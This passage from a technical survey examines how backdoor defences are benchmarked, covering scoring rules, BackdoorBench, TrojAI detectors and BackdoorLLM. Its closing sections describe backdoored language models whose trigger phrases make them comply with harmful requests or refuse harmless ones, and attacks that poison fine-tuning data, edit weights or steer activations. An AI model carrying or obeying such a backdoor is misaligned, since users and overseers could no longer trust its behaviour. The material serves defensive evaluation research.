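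Keenan and colleagues also had to choose a threshold for each filter, and they took the one with the highest DER. This is oracle tuning, since computing DER requires the ASR. It also guarantees filters a score of at least 0.5, because a filter can always reject nothing, as STRIP and another filter, TeCo, did against WaNet on CIFAR-10. Removal methods have no such minimum, and ABL scored 0.124 against the TrojanNN attack, which means that it lowered CA by at least 75 points. Keenan and colleagues' own filter changes the model's weights slightly many times and checks whether the loss on an input rises and falls together with the losses on trusted images. Averaged over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, one version of it scored 0.928, and the best older method, STRIP, scored 0.833. Both are filters, so the comparison between them is fairer than either one's lead over the removal methods.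 For real use, Keenan and colleagues suggest a threshold that rejects, for example, 5% of the trusted images, and the same rule would have been better for the table too.

### Costs outside ASR and CA

Clean accuracy (CA) after an attack shows how a defence affects the accuracy of a backdoored model. If only one model in a hundred has a backdoor, the defence will mostly run on clean models, so its score should include the accuracy they lose. Abad and colleagues found that many defences lower CA even without an attack, and they recommend always reporting CA for that case.

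Only about 5% of the papers in their survey report running time. Running time should be measured separately on clean and backdoored models, because some defences finish sooner on clean models while others take longer, perhaps because they keep searching for a backdoor that isn't there. Comparisons should also account for whether a defence runs once or repeatedly. Fine-pruning took 1,427 seconds in Wu and Wang's timings, but a filter that adds 0.05 seconds to each input will take longer in total after more than 28,540 inputs.

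Including running time in a score would require deciding how much ASR a second is worth, and any choice would be arbitrary. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* instead limit running time to 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. TrojAI lists running time next to fidelity, and its winning language-model entry took about 5 hours while the last-placed one took about 19. A limit seems best for ranking, as long as the tester also publishes the times.

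Repeated runs of the same defence can differ a lot. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the average with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation or the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). The coefficient is awkward for ASR because a good defence has an average close to zero. An average ASR of 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points has a coefficient of 1, while an average of 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points has a coefficient of 0.5 and looks steadier. The table should also include the worst run, because an average can hide a rare bad result. A defence that leaves an ASR of 1% in nine runs and 91% in the tenth averages 10%, the same as one that leaves 10% every time.

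Some runs produce no result. Besides the time-outs in Abad and colleagues' study, some runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. A defence that finishes only four times out of five has a real weakness, and averaging only the runs that finished hides it.

### Three defences and four rules

Suppose three defences meet the limits on CA and time. The table shows the ASR (%) that each leaves on three attacks, and four ways of summarising it.

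| Defence | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Mean | Worst case | Wins | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2 | 2 | 60 | 21.3 | 60 | 1 | 40 |
| D2 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 25.0 | 30 | 0 | 23 |
| D3 | 1 | 45 | 20 | 22.0 | 45 | 2 | 43 |

D1 has the lowest mean, D2 has the best worst case, and D3 wins on the most attacks. Regret measures how much worse a defence does on an attack than the best available defence would have done. Its worst-case value is

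$$R(d)=\max_{a}\Big[\mathrm{ASR}(d,a)-\min_{d'}\mathrm{ASR}(d',a)\Big].$$

The best results on A, B and C are 1, 2 and 20. The regrets are therefore 1, 0 and 40 for D1; 19, 23 and 10 for D2; and 0, 43 and 0 for D3. D2 has the smallest maximum regret, 23, so this rule also picks D2, but it puts D1 second, whereas the worst-case rule puts D1 last.

Now the tester adds a fourth attack that is a near-copy of C, with the same results. The means become 31 for D1, 26.25 for D2 and 21.5 for D3, so D1 falls from first place to last even though the defences haven't changed. D1's lead was already fragile with three attacks. If A and B are equally common, D3 has the lower mean once C makes up more than about 34% of attacks.

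Rankings of real results can depend just as much on the rule. Among the older methods in Keenan and colleagues' table, ANP has the highest average DER on two of the four datasets, more than any other method. STRIP leads on only one, but it has the highest overall average, and its worst dataset result is better than any other method's worst. In the Anti-BAD Challenge, the runner-up beat the winner on three of the six tasks by less than half a point each, and lost the other three by about eight points each. The organisers averaged the scores, which gave a clear winner, but counting task wins would have tied the two teams.

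### Why no rule avoids the problem

Machine-learning benchmarks that combine many tasks have the same difficulty. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only each task's ranking and count how often one model beats another. They apply Arrow's impossibility theorem to the benchmarks that use only rankings. With at least three models, no such method can simultaneously accept every possible set of rankings, place one model above another whenever every task does, prevent any one task from determining the result, and keep the order of two models unchanged when a third is added.

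In their example, three models compete on nine tasks. The first and second model each have ten pairwise wins and the third has seven. A fourth model enters that loses to the second on all nine tasks and to the first on six. The second model now has 19 wins and the first has 16, although every task still ranks the original three as before. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for the first model, but their rankings give 16.)

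They also measured how far such irrelevant changes could move the rankings of real benchmarks. The more the tasks disagreed about which model was best, the less stable the overall ranking was, with a correlation of 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that count wins. For averages, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task and so reduces its weight. A weak attack has much the same effect in a test of defences. If its ASR is only 40% without a defence, no two useful defences can differ by more than 40 points on it, so it counts for less in the mean. This is a problem for backdoor testing, because a good suite contains attacks that differ widely, and a single ranking is least stable under those conditions.

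Decision theorists have studied the same rules for choices where nobody can assign probabilities to what might happen. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, analysed them by the axioms they satisfy. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can meet five reasonable conditions together. Translated to defences, they are:

- Adding a defence doesn't change the order of the others.
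- Swapping the results of two attacks, neither more probable than the other, leaves two defences tied if that is their only difference.
- Duplicating an attack changes nothing.
- A defence that is at least as good on every attack, and better on one, ranks higher.
- If D1 ranks at least as high as D2, and D2 at least as high as D3, then D1 ranks at least as high as D3.

The mean fails the third condition, as the copy of attack C showed. The worst case is unaffected by duplicates but fails the fourth condition, because it ties a defence that leaves 30% on every attack with one that leaves 1%, 1% and 30%. Using the mean to break ties separates these two defences but brings back some sensitivity to duplicates. Worst-case regret fails the first and fourth conditions. Suppose a fourth defence leaves 90% on A, 90% on B and 15% on C. Nobody would choose it, but it lowers the best result on C to 15%,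 which raises D1's worst regret to 45 and leaves D3's at 43, so D3 moves ahead of D1.

A tester can reduce the effect of duplicates by averaging within each attack family first and then across families. D1 would then stay in first place even with the copy of C included. But somebody has to decide which attacks belong together, and Gustafsson's result suggests that such judgements are hard to avoid under any sensible rule.

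### Which rule suits which user

The mean suits someone who faces many kinds of attack and cares about the total damage, such as a platform that hosts thousands of models. It works best when each attack is weighted by how common it is, if there is evidence about that. The worst case suits a user whose attacker can find out which defence is in place and choose an attack accordingly. Against such an attacker, D1's good results on A and B don't help, because the attacker will use C.

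The worst-case rule is uninformative when some attack defeats every defence. If an attack leaves an ASR of 90% with D1 and D3 and 91% with D2, D2 drops to last place because of one percentage point, and its advantage on C no longer counts. Worst-case regret is more useful here. Its values stay at 40, 23 and 43, because no available defence does much better than the others on this attack.

Counting wins is harder to recommend. D3 beats D1 on A by a single point, a lead that might vanish if the tester repeated the run, yet this win counts as much as D3's 43-point loss to D1 on B. Counting wins makes sense when results are in units that can't be compared, but ASRs are all percentages.

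### Missing results

A missing result can raise a defence's rank. If D3 couldn't run against attack B, the mean of its remaining results would be 10.5%, by far the best of the three, because its worst result would be left out. Filling the gap with an estimate isn't much better. Zhang and Hardt estimated some missing scores from similar models when measuring disagreement, and warn that this may have made their measure less accurate. The risk is greater for defences, because a result is often missing when the defence had difficulty with the attack.

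How to treat a "not applicable" entry depends on whether the user could have known about it beforehand. A hospital with greyscale scans can see that Unicorn doesn't accept them and choose another defence, so the tester should rank Unicorn for colour images but not for greyscale. If a defence can't run because of some feature of the attack, such as a trigger in two pieces, the user has no warning. The model will probably go into service unprotected, so the entry should be the ASR without a defence. If that were 95% for attack B, D3 would come last with a mean of 38.7%. If the user's policy is to reject any model that the defence can't process, the entry should count as a rejection instead.

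Time-outs and crashes should be treated the same way, because the user ends up with no repaired model. If the test itself is at fault, the tester should drop the case for every defence, as with a failed attack. Keenan and colleagues excluded some combinations of attack and dataset after finding problems in the BackdoorBench data. To compare two defences purely as methods, a tester can also use only the attacks on which both ran, as long as the table lists them.

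### Keeping the whole table

A tester can report the Pareto front instead of naming one winner. One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the front is the set of defences that no other defence dominates. D1, D2 and D3 are all on the front, since each beats each of the others on some attack. A defence that left 25%, 50% and 35% would not be, because D2 does better on all three attacks. Duplicating an attack doesn't change the front, and adding a new defence removes an existing one only if the new one dominates it. The impossibility results don't apply to the front because it leaves many pairs of defences unranked.

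With many measures, though, nearly every defence ends up on the front. Even the one that left 90%, 90% and 15% qualifies, thanks to its result on attack C. Small chance differences can also keep a defence on it. It therefore helps to use a few measures that matter to users and to ignore differences smaller than the variation between runs. For example:

| Defence | Worst-case ASR | CA lost on clean models | Running time |
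|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 60% | 0.5 points | 10 minutes |
| D2 | 30% | 3 points | 1 hour |
| D3 | 45% | 1 point | 6 hours |

The values in the last two columns are invented, like the ASRs. All three defences are still on the front, but a user who knows their needs can now choose. Someone who can't accept losing more than two points of CA would rule out D2, then choose D3 if six hours is acceptable and D1 otherwise. Someone who expects a determined attacker and can accept the lower accuracy would choose D2. A single ranking would have made the choice for both users, using weights they hadn't agreed to.

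## What the large comparisons have found

A large benchmark runs every defence on the same attacks, datasets and networks, which removes many of the differences between separate papers. TrojanZoo, an early benchmark from 2020, included eight attacks and 14 defences. According to Wu and colleagues, it covered, among other things, how a trigger's size and transparency affect an attack, and how much usefulness a model loses when a defence makes it more robust. Later comparisons are bigger, but they disagree about how well the defences work, mostly because each team set up its tests differently.

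### BackdoorBench

For BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences. They used four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs, each 64 pixels square, in 200 classes. They trained three convolutional networks and a vision transformer on each dataset, with poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%.

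These choices allow 15,360 combinations. Wu and colleagues report 11,492 pairs of attack and defence, about three quarters of that number. Some of the missing combinations are impossible, such as clean-label attacks that poison 5% of CIFAR-100. They say three of the pruning defences also cannot run on the vision transformer, which has no batch normalisation layers.

Wu and colleagues' overview of the results covers one convolutional network at a poisoning rate of 5%, which is at most 768 of the pairs. In that setting, most defences reduced the ASR and kept clean accuracy close to that of the undefended network. Most also had a high defence effectiveness rate (DER) against BadNets but a low one against Blended. A new defence that beats recent attacks may therefore still fail against Blended, one of the oldest, and Wu and colleagues recommend keeping it as a baseline.

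For most defences, DER was also much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. The number of classes is probably not the only reason, because CIFAR-100 has half as many and did not show the same drop. Wu and colleagues conclude that future tests need large datasets. The drop appeared even though Tiny ImageNet is small by the standards of ordinary image recognition.

Another experiment trained a backdoor with one version of a trigger and tested it with others. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a BadNets patch in the top left corner also responded to a patch in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. With Blended, a stronger pattern than the one used in training often worked better. The results varied with the dataset, the network and the poisoning rate. A benchmark normally measures ASR with the trigger from training, so it would not show whether a repair that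 stops this trigger leaves the model open to a stronger version.

The choice of network also affects the attacks. When Wu and colleagues compared five attacks on three networks, BadNets worked especially well on VGG19-BN, an older design. WaNet and two other attacks with input-specific triggers generally did worse there than on the newer networks. A defence tested only on VGG19-BN would therefore be evaluated when BadNets is strong and WaNet is weak.

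### Over 3,000 runs with default settings

Abad and colleagues used a wider range of datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). They attacked four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) with BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. They ran every defence with its default settings, both on unpoisoned data and at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

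Their paper gives the number of defences as 16 in some places and 15 in others. The table of selected defences lists 16. Three of these, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, served only as detectors in a smaller test on ten backdoored models, so the main charts show 13.

The study comprised more than 3,000 runs. The successful ones took 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. Few groups could repeat the study, because with failed runs and preparation it used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

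### The leaders change with the dataset

On MNIST and CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that NAD and PDB gave the best balance of ASR and clean accuracy. NAD trains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, while PDB has the defender plant a protective backdoor during training. On MNIST, PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% with an ASR below 10% on average.

Neither was any use on ImageNet-1K. The table gives averages over the networks and attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%, in per cent.

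| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-100 | CA, CIFAR-100 | ASR, ImageNet-1K | CA, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 36.7 | 64.8 | no result | no result |
| NAD | 33.2 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1 | 55.2 | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| I-BAU | 24.6 | 40.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7 | 12.3 | 0.2 | 70.8 |
| BaDExpert | 73.9 | 82.1 | 57.3 | 76.8 |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5 | 57.9 | 84.6 | 16.0 |

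PDB is one of the three defences that did not always finish within ten hours. NAD finished, but its clean accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Meta-Sift, which searches the training data for a clean subset, is the only defence that combined a low ASR with useful accuracy on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy was about 12%, so anyone choosing a defence from those results would have rejected it.

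Even on CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD have only a modest lead. When scored by clean accuracy minus ASR, Trap and Replace beats both at the 1% rate. NAD is the best of the three at 0.5% and 5%, and PDB is the best at 20%. All three leave an ASR of at least 17% at every rate, which is poor for the best defences in a test.

NAD's ASR on ImageNet-1K was 50%, and it was also 50% when nobody had poisoned the data. NAD had probably damaged the networks so badly that each gave the same answer to every picture. The ASR is then 100% if that answer is the target class and 0% otherwise. The other averages for NAD and for Reback, a similarly damaging defence, fit this explanation, since 42.9% is three sevenths, 57.1% is four sevenths and 62.5% is five eighths. The ASR of such a network does not show whether the backdoor survived.

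Meta-Sift's reversal is harder to explain, and Abad and colleagues do not offer a reason. One possibility is that the ImageNet-1K runs started from networks already trained on clean ImageNet photographs, since training a large network on a million photographs from scratch usually takes far longer than this study's time limits. Retraining such a network on a small clean subset would preserve most of its accuracy without teaching it the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, a subset that small would not be enough for a network to learn a hundred new classes. If this guess is right, Meta-Sift's success depends on an extra resource, a trustworthy network to start from.

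A defence's performance depends on the network as well as the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the average ASR to about 7% with DenseNet-121, at a clean accuracy of about 63%. With the vision transformer, the ASR stayed at about 51%. On MNIST, many defences preserved the accuracy of all three convolutional networks but greatly reduced that of the transformer. Ranking defences on ResNet-18 alone, as is usual in this field, would not reveal these failures.

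The type of trigger made little difference on MNIST but a large difference on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD reduced the ASR of simple patches and overlays to 1% or less, but most defences failed to stop Narcissus, the clean-label attack. The defences with the lowest ASR against Narcissus also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%, while Trap and Replace had an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of 53%. Harder attacks are not always better tests, though. A filter called compatibility clustering left BadNets, the simplest of the five attacks, with an ASR of 93.8%.

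### Accuracy lost without an attack

The next table gives clean accuracy, in per cent, for the runs in which Abad and colleagues poisoned none of the training data. The top row is the average of their results for the four undefended networks.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 69.4 |
| ABL | 79.9 | 69.7 |
| PDB | 71.6 | no result |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1 | 0.1 |
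| NAD | 68.3 | 0.1 |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4 | 20.2 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | 14.7 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 1.2 |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6 | 70.9 |

PDB and NAD, the leading defences on CIFAR-100, reduce accuracy on that dataset by 8 and 12 points respectively. Many users would not accept so large a loss for protection against an attack that probably never happened.

It is suspicious that ABL seems to cause no loss of accuracy when there is no attack. The examples it makes the network unlearn are then all clean, so some loss would be normal. The software may have skipped the unlearning when there was no poison to find. With only 0.5% of ImageNet-1K poisoned, ABL's clean accuracy fell from 69.7% to 0.2%.

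BaDExpert, the input filter, has an average accuracy of 82.4% on CIFAR-100 and 78.7% on ImageNet-1K, higher than the undefended networks. Either some of its runs on the weaker networks are missing, or its accuracy counts only the inputs it accepted. The undefended average for ImageNet-1K is probably a little low. ResNet-18 scored 57.7% there after clean training but 64% to 65% after each attack, and a backdoor should not raise accuracy by six points.

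### TrojAI's hidden tests

BackdoorBench and the experiments of Abad and colleagues mostly concern defences that stop a backdoor from working. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, concentrated on detecting backdoors in finished models. IARPA started the programme in 2020, added backdoor removal to the programme's aims in 2022 and published the final report in January 2026.

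The programme paid several research teams to build detectors and had other groups test them. For each round, the testers trained a new collection of clean and backdoored models and divided it into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set so that the teams could develop detectors on it, and kept the other two hidden. Each team submitted its detector as a software container, a single file with the program and everything it needs to run. The US standards institute, NIST, ran the container on machines with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours.

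Reese and colleagues explain that researchers given the test models could have adjusted a detector by hand for each one, or studied a model's answers themselves. The programme was meant to test what the software could do alone. The holdout models were meant to catch a slower form of cheating, in which a team improves its score on the test models by trial and error over many submissions.

Altogether the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers and the largest were language models with up to nine billion parameters. The tasks included recognising images, finding objects in them, analysing text, spotting malicious software and moving through simulated environments. Some triggers worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. To teach a network such a condition, the testers also put the trigger on training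 images where the condition was not met and left their labels correct.

In the early rounds, the target was a cross-entropy of 0.345, half the cross-entropy from answering 50% every time. The best submission beat this target in each of the first 11 rounds. Detecting backdoors was much harder in the programme's later language models.

Two later rounds show why the programme moved from cross-entropy to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). In the eleventh numbered round, one team reduced its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over its later submissions, while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. In the next round, a detector that could output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92, had the best cross-entropy, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. Another detector in that round had the best AUC, 0.992, but a cross-entropy of 0.244.

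### Detectors on models from other rounds

A detector might score well in one round only because it had learned patterns specific to that round's models. To check this, Reese and colleagues took the detectors from three image classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran each one on the models from all three.

Detectors that did well in one round often did poorly on models from other rounds. The December 2020 detectors from a team at Arm and the University of California San Diego did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August and February. The SRI team's February 2021 detectors also did well in their own round but poorly on models from the two earlier rounds. The exception was a team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers, whose detectors became more general with each round. Some of its last detectors did well on the February and August models and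 reasonably well on the December models.

These three rounds had the same task and much the same method of making models, so they differed far less than, say, a patch attack on one dataset and an image-warping attack on another. Detectors still performed poorly, which suggests that they partly learn the testers' way of making models.

Reese and colleagues also compared scores on the training, test and holdout models of the February round. The Perspecta team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public training models but poorly on the hidden test and holdout models. Its next submission beat the round's target and did better on the hidden models but worse on the training models, so a comparison published on the training models alone would have ranked it below the earlier versions.

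For the teams examined, test scores were not much better than holdout scores. The teams had overfitted their detectors to the public models, but repeated submissions had apparently not led them to overfit to the hidden test. This is good evidence that a leaderboard can remain reliable after many entries, at least if it limits how often each team can submit.

### How many verdicts change with one setting

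The testers could also change a detector's settings, because they had the software. Reese and colleagues report such an experiment on two highly ranked detectors, from the ICSI and Perspecta teams. Both use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, in their decisions. The testers varied one setting at a time, trying 128 values within the team's suggested range and keeping the other settings at their recommended values. For each value, they retrained the detector and ran it on 119 models, 59 clean and 60 with backdoors.

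That makes 15,232 verdicts for each setting. The table shows how many were wrong. A verdict is wrong if the detector gave a clean model a probability of being backdoored above 50%, or a backdoored model one below 50%. The last column is the number of errors divided by 128.

| Detector | Setting varied | Wrong verdicts | Models misjudged on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | maximum number of features | 3,135 | 24.5 |
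| ICSI | learning rate | 1,559 | 12.2 |
| ICSI | number of trees | 920 | 7.2 |
| ICSI | maximum depth of a tree | 818 | 6.4 |
| ICSI | examples needed to split a branch | 212 | 1.7 |
| ICSI | examples needed at the end of a branch | 158 | 1.2 |
| Perspecta | learning rate | 1,382 | 10.8 |
| Perspecta | maximum depth of a tree | 1,139 | 8.9 |
| Perspecta | number of trees | 1,077 | 8.4 |
| Perspecta | amount of noise | 1,024 | 8.0 |
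| Perspecta | number of samples | 1,024 | 8.0 |

The ICSI detector misclassified between almost none and a fifth of the models, depending on which setting the testers varied. For the two settings with the fewest errors, the values that caused errors fell in a separate range, so a user could avoid them. For the maximum number of features and the learning rate, good and bad values overlapped, so no part of the range was clearly safe.

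Perspecta's detector was steadier but made more errors at its best. The totals suggest that it misjudged eight models whatever the value of its last two settings. It still ranked first on AUC when the testers selected it, while the ICSI detector ranked third, because a detector can put the models in nearly the right order and still give several of them probabilities on the wrong side of 50%.

The experiment covers only two detectors and one collection of models because it required so much computation. Reese and colleagues describe the models as object detectors, but their charts show attack strategies that the programme used in its cybersecurity rounds, so they probably mislabelled the models.

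### How the testers made the models

TrojAI produced two main kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would set off a backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does. Reese and colleagues found weight analysis fast and best suited to small models, provided the defender had other models for reference. It was much less effective on large models. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, although it takes far more computation.

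This comparison depends partly on how the testers made the backdoored models. Weight analysis was much easier when they fine-tuned one published model many times, because the results had similar weights and a detector could compare each one with the original to look for odd changes. When they trained every model from a different random start, the weights varied too much for this to work. The testers preferred the second method because it was a harder test, but they fine-tuned existing models in the object-detection and language-model rounds, where training from scratch would have cost too much. Trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch, so a benchmark with only one kind of model would favour one kind of detector.

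A 2026 USENIX Security study of more than 30,000 models found that detectors requiring no data failed on most pre-trained models. That fits the experience in TrojAI, where weight analysis was less effective on large models and without reference models.

False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI, because a badly trained model can look like a backdoored one. If a network often mistakes one sign for another, a detector may flag those errors as the effect of a trigger. The testers therefore tried to make all the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, and set aside those that were not accurate enough. But a buyer's models may not be so well trained, and detectors would probably raise more false alarms on them.

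Even 19,264 models are a very small fraction of those possible. Reese and colleagues estimated that the settings they could control in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and they analysed about 300. They could identify some features associated with lower detection accuracy, such as a small number of classes, but many combinations of settings never appeared.

### Agreements and disagreements

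No defence or detector in these studies kept its ranking when the conditions changed. BackdoorBench reported a drop in performance on Tiny ImageNet, Abad and colleagues found that PDB and NAD failed on ImageNet-1K, and TrojAI found that detectors could not handle models from a neighbouring round. The studies measured different things on different models, so one team's mistake is unlikely to explain the pattern.

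The studies also agree more than they seem to about the poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues conclude that defences get weaker as the rate rises, while Wu and colleagues found that heavy poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove. But in both sets of results, the effect of the rate depends on the type of defence. On CIFAR-100, the average ASR after Spectral Signatures, a filter, rose from 41.4% at a rate of 0.5% to 95.3% at 20%. After PDB, it rose from 34.3% at 0.5% to 36.7% at 1%, then fell to 20.7% at 20%. Some of that fall is because Narcissus is missing at the higher rates, but PDB shows no steep rise like the filter's.

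The large comparisons disagree most clearly about clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that most defences preserved it, while Abad and colleagues found severe losses, even on CIFAR-100, which both teams used. I-BAU, which both teams tested, halved the average accuracy on that dataset in Abad and colleagues' study. Three differences in protocol probably explain much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues gave the defences that fine-tune a model 5% of the training set as clean data, whereas Abad and colleagues ran each defence's official code with its default settings. Wu and colleagues' overview also uses a single convolutional network, while Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 averages include a vision transformer, on which many defences did worst. Finally, the two teams had only a handful of defences in common.

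Most defences struggled with Blended in BackdoorBench, but Abad and colleagues report that NAD, which is in both studies, nearly eliminated simple overlays on CIFAR-100. However, NAD often had less to remove in their experiments. Without a defence, Blended's average ASR on CIFAR-100 was 99% on the transformer but only between 37% and 51% on the three convolutional networks.

The studies of detectors differ most in what they gave the defender. TrojAI's teams reached AUCs above 0.95 in several rounds, but in the early image rounds they had about 1,000 labelled models to learn from, made by the same people and in the same way as the hidden test models. Abad and colleagues gave their three detectors no such examples. The detectors usually caught BadNets and AdvDoor, but Narcissus evaded them. A company that has downloaded one suspicious model is much closer to this second situation. TrojAI moved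 towards it in later rounds by publishing fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored.

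## Comparing defences for language models

Because a language model writes text, an attacker who plants a backdoor in one can choose almost any behaviour, whereas a backdoored classifier can only pick the wrong class. The trigger might make a chatbot insult its user, refuse a harmless request or explain how to rob a bank.

This makes it much harder to search for the attacker's target. Neural Cleanse tries every class, which would take only two searches for a classifier that sorts film reviews into good and bad. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about $10^{45}$ different sequences of ten tokens. The attack may also have no fixed reply to find. For example, a jailbreak backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and each request gets a different reply.

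A backdoor trigger in text can be an odd word, an ordinary sentence, a Shakespearean style, a sentence structure or a topic. Searching for one is difficult partly because words are discrete. A defender can brighten a pixel slightly and see whether the prediction changes, but cannot make a similarly small change to a word. Searches for text triggers therefore usually adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and may produce embeddings that match no real word.

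### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A tester can measure a classifier's ASR by comparing labels, but needs a rule for judging a chatbot's replies. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark presented at NeurIPS in 2025, tested defences against jailbreaking backdoors and against targeted refusal, in which the trigger makes the model turn down harmless requests. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) follows the benchmark in recognising refusals by keywords. In its jailbreak tests, it counts any reply to a triggered harmful request as a successful attack unless the reply contains a refusal.

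Under this rule, a ruined model can look like a repaired one. The table shows the ASRs of two useless models.

| Model after the defence | ASR, jailbreaking | ASR, targeted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 0% | 100% |
| Writes only gibberish | 100% | 0% |

Each model would come first in one ranking and last in the other, so testing both kinds of backdoor exposes them. A test of ordinary usefulness should too, but such tests differ in what they detect. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares models fine-tuned on poisoned data with models fine-tuned on clean data. The poisoned and clean models mostly had similar accuracy on three tests of common sense and science. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the poisoned models scored from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than the clean ones. A limit on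 lost accuracy could therefore disqualify a defence on one test but not on another.

Language model comparisons need an unpoisoned model for reference, just as image comparisons do. In BackdoorLLM, the original Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 83% of harmful requests containing a trigger, although it had never been trained on the trigger. After poisoning, the average was 89%. Restoring the original model perfectly would therefore hardly change the ASR.

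### Four kinds of attack in BackdoorLLM

Li and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments with eight attacks. Their main models were GPT-2, three sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker changes | Attacks | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | fine-tuning examples | BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, MTBA, CTBA | seven |
| Weight poisoning | the weights, directly | BadEdit | none |
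| Hidden-state steering | activations while the model runs | TA² | none |
| Chain-of-thought | worked examples in the prompt | BadChain | none |

They left the last three kinds of attack out of the defence tests because they found no public defences for them. Two of these attacks were unreliable. BadEdit needs only 13 to 23 examples to edit a backdoor into the weights, and it succeeded almost every time on GPT-2. On Llama-2-7B, when used to steer the model's answers, its ASR was 41% with the trigger and 45% without it. TA² adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful replies. On Llama-2-13B, it had no effect on jailbreaking when the model wrote freely (25% with the attack and 28% without), but it reached 98% when the model had to choose between two given answers.

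The BadChain attack was more effective against models that were better at reasoning. It adds a false step, such as multiplying the correct answer by 2.1, to the worked examples in a prompt, and the model copies that step when the trigger appears. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B included the false step in 82.5% of its replies but reached the attacker's answer in only 8.6%. The figures for Llama-3-70B were 99.2% and 84.4%. Either rate could be reported as the ASR, although for Llama-2-7B the first is almost ten times the second.

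The five data-poisoning attacks are less varied than they seem, because they share three triggers. BadNets uses the word "BadMagic", VPI the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" and Sleeper the phrase "Current year: 2024". MTBA puts one of these triggers into each example, and CTBA puts in all three. VPI was designed for triggers that are topics, but here its trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of the instruction, so the defence tests include no real topic trigger. The poisoning rate is also high, at 50% for jailbreaking, where the fine-tuning data contained 400 triggered requests with harmful replies and 400 untriggered ones with refusals.

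### Which defences failed in BackdoorLLM

Li and colleagues tested the seven defences on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. One defence, which uses GPT-4 to check whether a prompt contains a trigger, performed poorly on the refusal task. The table gives the average ASR, in per cent, of the five attacks against each of the other six defences.

| Defence | Targeted refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09 | 84.24 |
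| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 37.99 | 83.82 |
| Quantization (storing weights in 4 bits) | 81.50 | 83.03 |
| Pruning half of the weights | 27.20 | 85.66 |
| Changing the decoding temperature | 18.05 | 83.57 |
| CleanGen | 0.09 | 42.22 |
| CROW | 4.66 | 85.62 |

The 84.24% in the top row comes from Li and colleagues' table of attacks. Their table of defences gives 96.14%, but that average and the five results behind it are identical to those for another task, misclassifying the sentiment of film reviews. The lower figure also fits their remark that some defences raised the ASR, since no jailbreaking result in the defence table is higher than the undefended result printed beside it. Five of the defences seem to cut the jailbreaking ASR by 10 to 13 points when compared with the wrong baseline, but they change it by less than 1.5 points when compared with the right one.

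CROW's results show that testing a defence on a single task can be misleading. CROW fine-tunes the model on a few clean prompts while keeping its internal representations consistent from one layer to the next. It nearly removed the refusal backdoors but had no effect on the jailbreak backdoors. Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed refusal is easier to unlearn because the trigger always leads to the same words. They also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which would help a jailbreak backdoor.

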